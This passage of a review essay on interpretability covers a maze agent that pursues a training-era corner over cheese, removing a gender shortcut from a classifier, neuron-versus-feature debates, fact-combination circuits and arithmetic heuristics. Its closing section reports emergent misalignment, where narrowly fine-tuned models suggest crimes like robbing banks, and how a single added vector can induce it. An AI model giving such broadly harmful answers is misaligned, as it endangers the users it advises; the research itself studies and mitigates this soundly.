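Researchers should then repeat the interventions on new inputs, because a circuit may be specific to the examples that revealed it. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because they found that early components typically respond to particular words, which may not recur in the test sentences. Researchers also need to test whether the interventions damage unrelated abilities, and to ablate an equal number of randomly chosen components for comparison. An untrained network is another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that popular methods, even causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

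### A maze agent that sometimes goes for the cheese

Besides the CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese for agent n was somewhere in the top-right n × n squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the agent with n = 5, a convolutional network with 3.5 million weights. When they placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right, where the cheese had been in training.

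Mini and colleagues studied mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. In 5,239 such mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of cases. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese if it was far from the corner, or far from the decision square in either walking or straight-line distance. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that can't walk through walls. They suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, though they are less sure of the effect of straight-line distance than of walking distance.

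A convolutional network arranges its activations in channels. Each channel applies one pattern detector across the whole picture and stores the results in a grid whose positions correspond to positions in the picture. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels with 16 × 16 activations each, or 32,768 in total. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose positive values followed the cheese.

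The researchers tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the network's behaviour. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

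A second measurement is less favourable. Here the team averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the cheese-tracking channels, the swap had about 70% of its full effect even when the cheese had not moved. The average probably understates the cheese's influence, since on many squares the best move is the same for either destination. But Mini and colleagues concede that the result is weaker than one would expect if the channels carried only information about the cheese. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves in general.

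Mini and colleagues changed one activation out of 32,768 by setting a single point in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how completely they could redirect the agent, they removed the cheese, chose a target square and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the shortest path to it, which makes long and short paths comparable.

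On 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. The score reflects the probability of making the right move at each step, not the chance of reaching the target square. An agent that makes the right move with probability 0.695 has only about a 3% chance of making ten right moves in a row. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must contain other mechanisms that respond to cheese. Squares far from the route to the top right were the hardest to target.

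Mini and colleagues also built steering vectors, including a cheese vector, which is the difference between the activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese at decision squares, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the cheese vector had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

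All 11 channels relate to the goal the developers intended. Mini and colleagues did not find comparable channels for the corner, which is the wrong goal.

### Whether there is a goal to locate

A network may have no channels that carry its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that an agent's internals need not contain its whole goal, because the environment partly defines what the goal is. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They add that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, and that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or any food.

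The maze agent's "cheese-tracking" channels may in fact track yellow patches, because Mini and colleagues moved and removed the cheese but did not report replacing it with another yellow object. Langosco and colleagues' other maze agent chose a yellow gem over a red line, which makes this a real possibility. The difference has no consequences as long as cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, but it would matter in a maze with a yellow gem, where the agent might misgeneralise.

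However, editing channel 55 redirected the agent. Some internal state therefore represents a place and influences where the agent goes, even if the environment determines whether to call that state "cheese". The maze results are compatible with Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that goals need not be *completely* internal, but they fit less well with the further conclusion that researchers cannot directly probe for goals.

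To support that conclusion, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the classifiers they tried may have been too limited, though linear and non-linear ones both failed. Such a classifier has to find a code that hundreds of networks share, whereas Mini and colleagues only had to find the code that one network had learned, and they could use activations and interventions to do so. The experiment is better evidence that each new network requires its own search than it is for their conclusion.

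The objection seems strongest for the corner. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brains encode progress through a task rather than the goal. Perhaps the maze agent likewise has no representation of the corner, only a tendency to go up and right that is spread over many weights. It often stopped short of the corner, which would be odd for an agent with a precise destination. Mini and colleagues did not test this.

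Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations than search for goals inside the agents. This avoids the conceptual problem, but researchers again face the older problem of thinking of the right situation to simulate.

### Deleting a gender shortcut from a classifier

Marks and colleagues looked for a shortcut in a classifier of short professional biographies. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession were perfectly correlated. On a balanced test set that also included female professors and male nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time.

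No labelled example in the training data separates the two rules, so the first step of the usual procedure is impossible. Marks and colleagues instead ranked components by their effect on the classifier's answers to its ordinary training data, and a person then decided which of the important components had nothing to do with profession. This method, which they call SHIFT, requires components that a person can understand, so they used sparse autoencoders to obtain them.

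Researchers use autoencoders because of superposition. A 500-dimensional space can hold only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each input contains only a few properties, a network can give every property its own direction and tolerate the slight overlap. This would explain why many single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated properties.

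A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions by rebuilding an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are fixed directions, which researchers call features. The numbers f₁, f₂ and so on measure how strongly each feature is present in this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the f values, so most of them are zero for any given input. Marks and colleagues allowed 64 times as many features as x has entries. The error terms still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, and researchers cannot interpret whatever a model computes there.

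The search found 67 features that influenced the classifier. Marks and colleagues looked at the passages that most strongly activated each feature and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same biased data. The table gives the results on the balanced set, where a gender score of 50% means that the answers are unrelated to gender. The "worst group" is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession had the lowest profession accuracy.

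| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier came close to one trained on balanced data. Retraining did not bring the shortcut back, even though gender still predicted every training label. It raised profession accuracy by 4.6 points, which suggests that the deletions had also removed some useful information.

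SHIFT works because a person supplies the knowledge, missing from the data, that gender should not count. That person need not suspect gender beforehand but has to recognise it in a list of features. This was fairly easy here because there were 67 features and the shortcut has an everyday name. Feature descriptions can also mislead. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of features from a language model. The features in each group have similar short descriptions, but only one of them steers the model's answer to a given question.

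Most of the follow-up has used SHIFT to grade autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) turned it into an automatic test with the score

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A is profession accuracy after the deletions, before them, and for a classifier trained without the bias. By this formula, Marks and colleagues' result without further training would score about 0.86. *Aligned Training* (2026) still relies on the test to show that a new way of training autoencoders separates gender from profession better than a standard one.

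*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automatic version of SHIFT, in which a probe trained to predict gender selects the features to delete. This makes the test easy to run and repeat, but it removes SHIFT's main advantage for finding unknown failures, because someone must now name the shortcut and label examples of it.

### Heads and directions as alternatives

Attention heads are a natural unit to examine when a failure depends on where a network gets its information, as in the bracket and question tasks. There are few of them, so researchers can test each one exactly. But a head usually has several functions, so removing it to eliminate a shortcut would probably disrupt its other functions.

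A direction can be narrower, and it takes little compute to find one by subtracting one set of activations from another, as with the cheese vector. But the researcher has to know what to contrast, and a direction may not have one fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four behaviours in a language model at four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each produced one behaviour but whose sum produced an unrelated third.

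These vectors came from an optimisation that searched for such effects, so directions found by subtraction may well produce fewer of them. Hewitt sees no reason to think those directions are more natural, but accepts that some directions may work in the simple way. The maze agent is another reason for caution, since subtracting the cheese vector had a large effect but adding it had none.

### The return to neurons

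Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Circuits made of neurons were also larger. For verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes, mostly autoencoder features, explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features depended on where the neurons were measured. Marks and colleagues counted any single entry of an activation vector as a neuron, including entries in the output of a feed-forward block, where the block has already mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, in the much larger model Llama 3.1 8B, and needed about 100 times fewer units on the same kind of sentences. With a better ranking method, around 200 neurons reproduced the model's performance almost perfectly, on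 par with autoencoder features. This removes the objection that neuron circuits are too large, but it does not show that a person could interpret the neurons well enough to perform SHIFT.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that people can read most neural networks. It disputes evidence for superposition that Cammarata had helped to produce. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata changed the network's architecture, but not its size or training data, 99–100% of them were. When he trained smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated things.

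Cammarata's work directly challenges the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons. He attributes most of the mixtures that do occur to neurons gradually expanding what they detect. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" without that history. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary and notes that the figure depends on what counts as a single job.

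Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements on a larger Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

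A reply by inneratom-ai, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These figures cover everything a model does with a token, and Arora and colleagues found that the circuit for one behaviour can be far smaller. The figures also measure only how many neurons matter, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether 90% of them have one main job.

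*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic Fellows Program) answers three objections to using neurons to interpret models: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

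Even if a neuron adds only one concept at a time, deleting it to remove a shortcut may affect other concepts it adds on different inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to read in each case, but ablating it to remove the first association could also weaken the second. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* finds that even the neurons most strongly linked to a concept respond to others too, with activations for different concepts falling into largely separate ranges. Intervening only within the relevant range might therefore do less damage.

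None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, where a neuron fires for unrelated things. The neurons across all layers far outnumber the dimensions of the stream they write to, so their output vectors have to overlap, however readable each neuron is. Cammarata's evidence counts against one explanation of messy neurons and weakens the case for always starting with an autoencoder.

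It is also unclear how accurate the new descriptions would be on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the Goodfire results by recalling that interpretability research set out to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's description comes mostly from the texts that activate it, so it could miss a role that appears only on unfamiliar inputs, like the first-symbol rule in the bracket networks.

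Practical tests so far are encouraging but mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including models with emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples).

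## Tracing a reasoning failure to the layout of a circuit

Sometimes a network has the information it needs but stores it in the wrong place. While a transformer processes a token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a step in a higher layer cannot retrieve a fact stored only in a lower one. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used this to explain why small transformers that had learned to combine facts could not combine some of the facts they had learned. A behavioural test would also have revealed the failure, but tracing the circuit explained it, and the explanation implies changes that should fix it.

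### Generalisation that arrives late

Wang and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations, giving 40,000 single facts. The facts are written in arbitrary symbols, but in English two of them might read "Mira's teacher is Tomas" and "Tomas's birth year is 1961".

The training data contained all the single facts and many combined facts, such as "the birth year of Mira's teacher is 1961", which the network had to complete without writing down the intermediate step, Tomas. These combinations used only 95% of the single facts. The other 5%, called isolated facts here, appeared in training only on their own. The in-distribution test used new combinations of the 95%, and the out-of-distribution test used combinations of isolated facts.

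After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on the in-distribution test had not exceeded 9.2%. With further training, in-distribution accuracy kept rising and was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. Researchers first described it in 2022 in small algorithmic puzzles, and the bracket networks that settled late on the Nested rule are a similar case. But accuracy on the isolated facts was still zero after two million steps.

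Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. In one experiment, there were 7.2 combined training facts for each of the 38,000 non-isolated facts, or 273,600 in all. A network that memorises everything must store these and the 40,000 single facts, which makes 313,600 items. A network that looks up two facts in turn needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay and the general tendency of training towards simpler solutions gradually favour the lookup. (Other researchers describe the same shift in terms of the loss landscape.)

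If this is right, grokking should come sooner when there are more combinations per single fact, because the network then has more to memorise. The results matched this prediction. With 18 combinations per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the dataset at the same ratio did not have this effect. Stronger weight decay also sped up grokking.

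### The circuit for combining two facts

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues combined activation patching with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an intermediate activation to see which token it most resembles. The input for the example has three tokens: "Mira", "teacher" and "birth year". After grokking, the network processes them as follows:

1. In the layers up to layer 5, at the token "teacher", it looks up Mira's teacher and holds the result, Tomas.
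2. In the same layers, at the token "birth year", it keeps hold of the relation for later.
3. In the layers from 5 to 8, it brings Tomas and "birth year" together, looks up Tomas's birth year and outputs 1961.

Tomas could already be read from layer 5 when grokking began, but had very little influence on the answer. That influence grew strongly during grokking, so the network was mainly learning the lookup in the upper layers at this stage.

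That lookup requires a copy of "Tomas's birth year is 1961" in the upper layers. When the network learns this fact in isolation, "Tomas" is an input token, so the lower layers can retrieve the year. Training encourages the network to store another copy in the upper layers only if the fact also appears as the second step of a combination, which never happens for an isolated fact. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the network still finds the right intermediate entity when the facts are isolated, but by then the computation has passed the layers that store Tomas's birth year.

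### The circuit for comparing two facts

The comparison task also requires two facts. Suppose Mira's birth year is 1990. Given "age", "Mira" and "Tomas", the network has to answer "younger". The artificial world for this task had 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and 10% of the single facts never appeared in a comparison during training. The network again generalised only through grokking, but this time it also succeeded at comparing the facts left out of the training comparisons.

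The circuit's layout explains this. The lower layers look up Mira's value at the token "Mira" and Tomas's value at the token "Tomas" in parallel. At the token "age", the network prepares the three possible answers (younger, the same age and older). The upper layers then compare the two values and pick an answer. Both lookups take place in the lower layers, where every individual fact is stored, so the circuit also works for facts that haven't been part of a comparison before. The upper layers need to store only how values compare, and the same 20 values recur across all entities.

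In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out the single facts about some entities and trained the network on only a small sample of comparisons between these entities and others. The network correctly answered 99.3% of questions about pairs of these entities, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing values, although it was never directly trained to predict them.

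Both tasks seem to require finding two facts and using them, so the questions alone would have given a researcher little reason to expect different results. But the model can look up both facts at once in the comparison task, while in the combination task it has to finish one lookup before starting the other.

### Repairs that follow from the explanation

The storage account predicts that an isolated fact should work as the first step of a combination, because the lower layers store it, and fail only as the second. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, although success with isolated first steps came later in training than ordinary generalisation. When they removed certain facts from the second step of every training combination, the network failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts in that position, even though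 it had seen them in other roles.

If the problem is that the upper layers lack a copy, letting them use the lower layers' copy should solve it. Wang and colleagues therefore forced the last four layers to have the same weights as the first four. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts then rose, though much more slowly than on ordinary ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the test and reported figures for each kind of question, including some on natural-language data drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts:

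| First step | Second step | Separate layers | Shared layers, symbols | Shared layers, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | Ordinary fact | Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated fact | Ordinary fact | Improves late | 97% | 98% |
| Ordinary fact | Isolated fact | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated fact | Isolated fact | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

These results are for a GPT-2-style network. With a more modern design based on Llama, the result for two isolated facts in the symbolic task was only 54%, so sharing layers helps a lot but does not fully solve the problem.

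To find out why sharing works, Zhang and colleagues compared the network's internal state halfway through, where it represents an intermediate entity such as Tomas, with its state near the input when "Tomas" is a token. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was about 0 with separate layers and 0.81 with shared ones. Sharing therefore leads the network to represent an entity it has worked out much as it represents one it has read, so it can use the same lookup for both. In another experiment, the team kept the layers separate and trained only the upper ones on isolated facts, supplied as internal states instead of tokens. This also improved accuracy substantially, without any combined examples of those facts.

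Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the training data. They repeated each single fact once with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved "Tomas" and "birth year" to the positions they would occupy in the second step of a combination. In a small world of 200 entities, accuracy on isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%. In the original world of 2,000 entities, it improved but had not reached 100% when training ended.

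The account also explains why writing out its steps helps a model. Once the model has written "Tomas", the name enters the lowest layer as a token, and the ordinary lookup works. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites a similar conclusion from an analysis of storage capacity, that a model often has to learn each fact twice if it doesn't write out its steps. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) also finds that networks trained to write the intermediate entity reuse the same weights for both steps.

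### Where storage is not the whole story

Venuto and Venuto showed the network isolated facts in the second-step position, which would be enough on a purely storage-based account. This failed when ordinary facts kept their original format and worked only when they appeared with the placeholder too. They hypothesise that the ordinary facts connect the new format to the rule the network has learned from combinations. The result shows that a fact has to be stored in a form that the second lookup can use, as well as in the right place.

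How the network represents the intermediate entity also matters. Ye and colleagues could decode the entity from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases for ordinary facts before the network had generalised at all. As with nesting depth in the bracket networks, being able to decode the entity did not mean that the network used it. Generalisation was more closely tied to whether the internal states for the same entity, reached by different routes, formed a tight cluster.

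The results in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* are harder to reconcile with this explanation. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with shared layers, then taught them 2,000 new facts. The networks could often use a new fact as the first step of a combination straight away, but they failed when they needed one as the second step, even though they had found the right intermediate entity. Missing storage in the upper layers cannot explain this, since the upper and lower layers use the same weights. To use the new facts as second steps, the networks needed more training on combinations of them, or another long phase of grokking.

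He and colleagues also produced what they call fake grokking, by adding training examples that used isolated facts only as second steps. Accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, and ended at a comparable level, but the networks did not reach their answers through the correct intermediate entity. They memorised new facts without learning to combine them with old ones.

It is less certain that large language models use the same circuit. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether they carry out the steps in order from lower to higher layers. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) summarises the finding that the answer can become readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate entity. A model trained on a large amount of text may have already seen many of the combinations, or may reach an answer through several partial associations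 at once, so a circuit found in a network trained on only 40,000 facts may not exist in it.

### How larger models do now

In 2024, combining facts without written steps was still hard for the best models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including GPT-4o, that failed to combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This fits the storage account if the real fact had appeared in enough different contexts during the original training, though the experiment doesn't establish that it had.

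Newer models are much better at answering multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, required immediate answers to questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Gemini's prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model extra tokens to compute on. Without the counting, it got 46% and 18%. These tests date from January 2026 and scores were rising steeply, so current models may score higher.

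These results still show a contrast between parallel and sequential lookups. Adding two recalled numbers requires two lookups that can happen in parallel, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of such questions right. When the question asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that depends on the sum, accuracy fell to 36%. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. Greenblatt had expected an even larger advantage for adding several facts over chaining them. The extra step may also be harder for other reasons, so the results support the account only weakly.

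Scale and training data matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on short two-step questions about birth years. The models had up to 8 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The prompt contained the facts, so where training had stored them can't explain the failure. In Greenblatt's test, by contrast, Opus 4.5 chained two or three lookups perfectly when the prompt supplied the facts in tables and repeated them.

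### Arithmetic from many small rules

The circuits for combining and comparing facts each have a few clear stages. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found a much less orderly mechanism. Their main example is Llama3-8B, which treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 onwards, neurons in the feed-forward blocks build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and 91% of these can be matched to a simple pattern. Some respond when a number or the answer lies in a certain range. Others respond to a remainder, such as "leaves 2 when divided by 5", or to a digit in a certain position.

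Many of these neurons directly favour the answers that fit their pattern. Their combined effect on a candidate answer r is

score(r) = sum over neurons of (activation for 226 and 68) × (weight the neuron gives to r)

One real neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and three other neurons raise the scores of numbers with 5 as the tens digit, numbers that leave 3 when divided by 5, and even numbers. The tens digit narrows the range to 150–159, the remainder leaves 153 and 158, and only 158 is even. So 158 gets the highest score, although no neuron computes 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". The real model's rules are more numerous and less exact, and each changes the scores only slightly.

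Ablation supports the account. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted their pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy generally fell less on prompts that didn't fit the pattern. Removing neurons that matched several patterns in the same prompt did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns did not match.

A model that relies on a bag of heuristics, unlike a child who has mastered column subtraction, should fail on scattered problems where the heuristics' combined push happens to favour a wrong answer. Nikankin and colleagues tested two possible causes of such failures on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. They found no sign that the model fails for lack of relevant neurons, since the failed prompts had more of them on average. The neurons did give the correct answer a slightly weaker total push on those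 prompts. This fits the account, but the average difference is too small to predict reliably which sums a model will get wrong. The account also suggests that wrong answers should often be near misses, for example in the right range but with the wrong last digit.

Later papers disagree about whether the small rules are the whole mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that many of them are fragments of circuits that handle one digit at a time. A neuron that responds to answers leaving a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be part of a circuit for the last digit, and one that responds to 200–290 may belong to a circuit for higher digits. The evidence so far is a small qualitative analysis. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines steady growth with repeating cycles. It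 proposes that the models add by combining positions on the helix, much as one adds angles on a clock. Neurons that read from such a helix could well look like detectors of ranges and remainders, so this account may be partly compatible with the small rules. For multiplication, *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng and colleagues) supports the small-rules account, finding that models learn simple shortcuts first and more complex ones later, but do not learn a general algorithm.

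We can infer little about the best current models from errors on sums this small. Even Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, and in Greenblatt's test both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died in all 128 attempts, without writing out any steps. This explanation of arithmetic errors has not led to a repair as specific as sharing layers. Nikankin and colleagues think better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, because there is no single faulty part to correct. They add that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently, since the methods taught at school depend on separating digits.

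## Explaining broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

A language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. It is another case of underspecification, because the examples fit both "behave badly on this subject" and "behave badly", and models often learn something close to the broader rule. Unlike the transformers that could not combine facts, these are large commercial and open models, so researchers cannot work out every step of the computation. Instead, they have looked for what fine-tuning changes inside the model.

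### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found that the training data need not be code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers never did, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning itself is responsible. When the team asked a model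 trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The team scored each model on 44 questions. A second model judged whether an answer showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. This may partly reflect the scoring, because training on obviously wrong advice also led to more absurd answers, which the judge counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

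The loss of safety training cannot be the main cause of broad misalignment after fine-tuning on bad examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before the experiment, it scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

Only some flaws in the training data have this effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, such as vulnerable functions from public software and poor solutions to maths problems. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, misalignment stayed below 1%. The effect is therefore best established for artificial data in which one source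 produces the same sort of bad answer thousands of times.

The size of the effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. Percentages from different studies are therefore not comparable, and comparisons with a matched benign control deserve more weight than any single rate.

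### One added vector

Researchers looking for a mechanism wanted the smallest change to a model that still produces the effect. Turner and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Wang and colleagues, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent.

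They also shrank the fine-tuning itself. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight, but a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest version, which has rank 1, a matrix W that used to turn its input x into Wx now produces

Wx + (a · x)b

where a and b are the only things that training adjusts. The number a · x measures how far the input points along a, and the model adds the vector b in that proportion. Turner and colleagues could induce emergent misalignment with one such adapter on one matrix. Everything the model had learned from thousands of examples then amounted to adding one fixed vector in varying amounts. This is almost the same as steering, except that the strength depends on the input.

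Adding one vector can produce complex behaviour, because later layers can use that vector in many ways. But it is hard to see how such an adapter could store instructions for being malicious about money, medicine and politics. More plausibly, the added vector triggers something the model could already do.

Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a direction that carries the change. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers. Adding the resulting vector to the original model made it misaligned. They also ablated the direction. If u is the vector scaled to length 1 and h is an activation, ablation replaces h with

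h − (h · u)u

which removes whatever part of h lies along u and leaves the rest. As Wang and colleagues recount, this made many different misaligned models more aligned, although the direction came from only one of them. So models fine-tuned on different bad advice had come to depend on something similar.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes a model's weights in similar directions. It also reports that models whose weights lie between those of two misaligned models are harmful too.

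### The heads behind the direction

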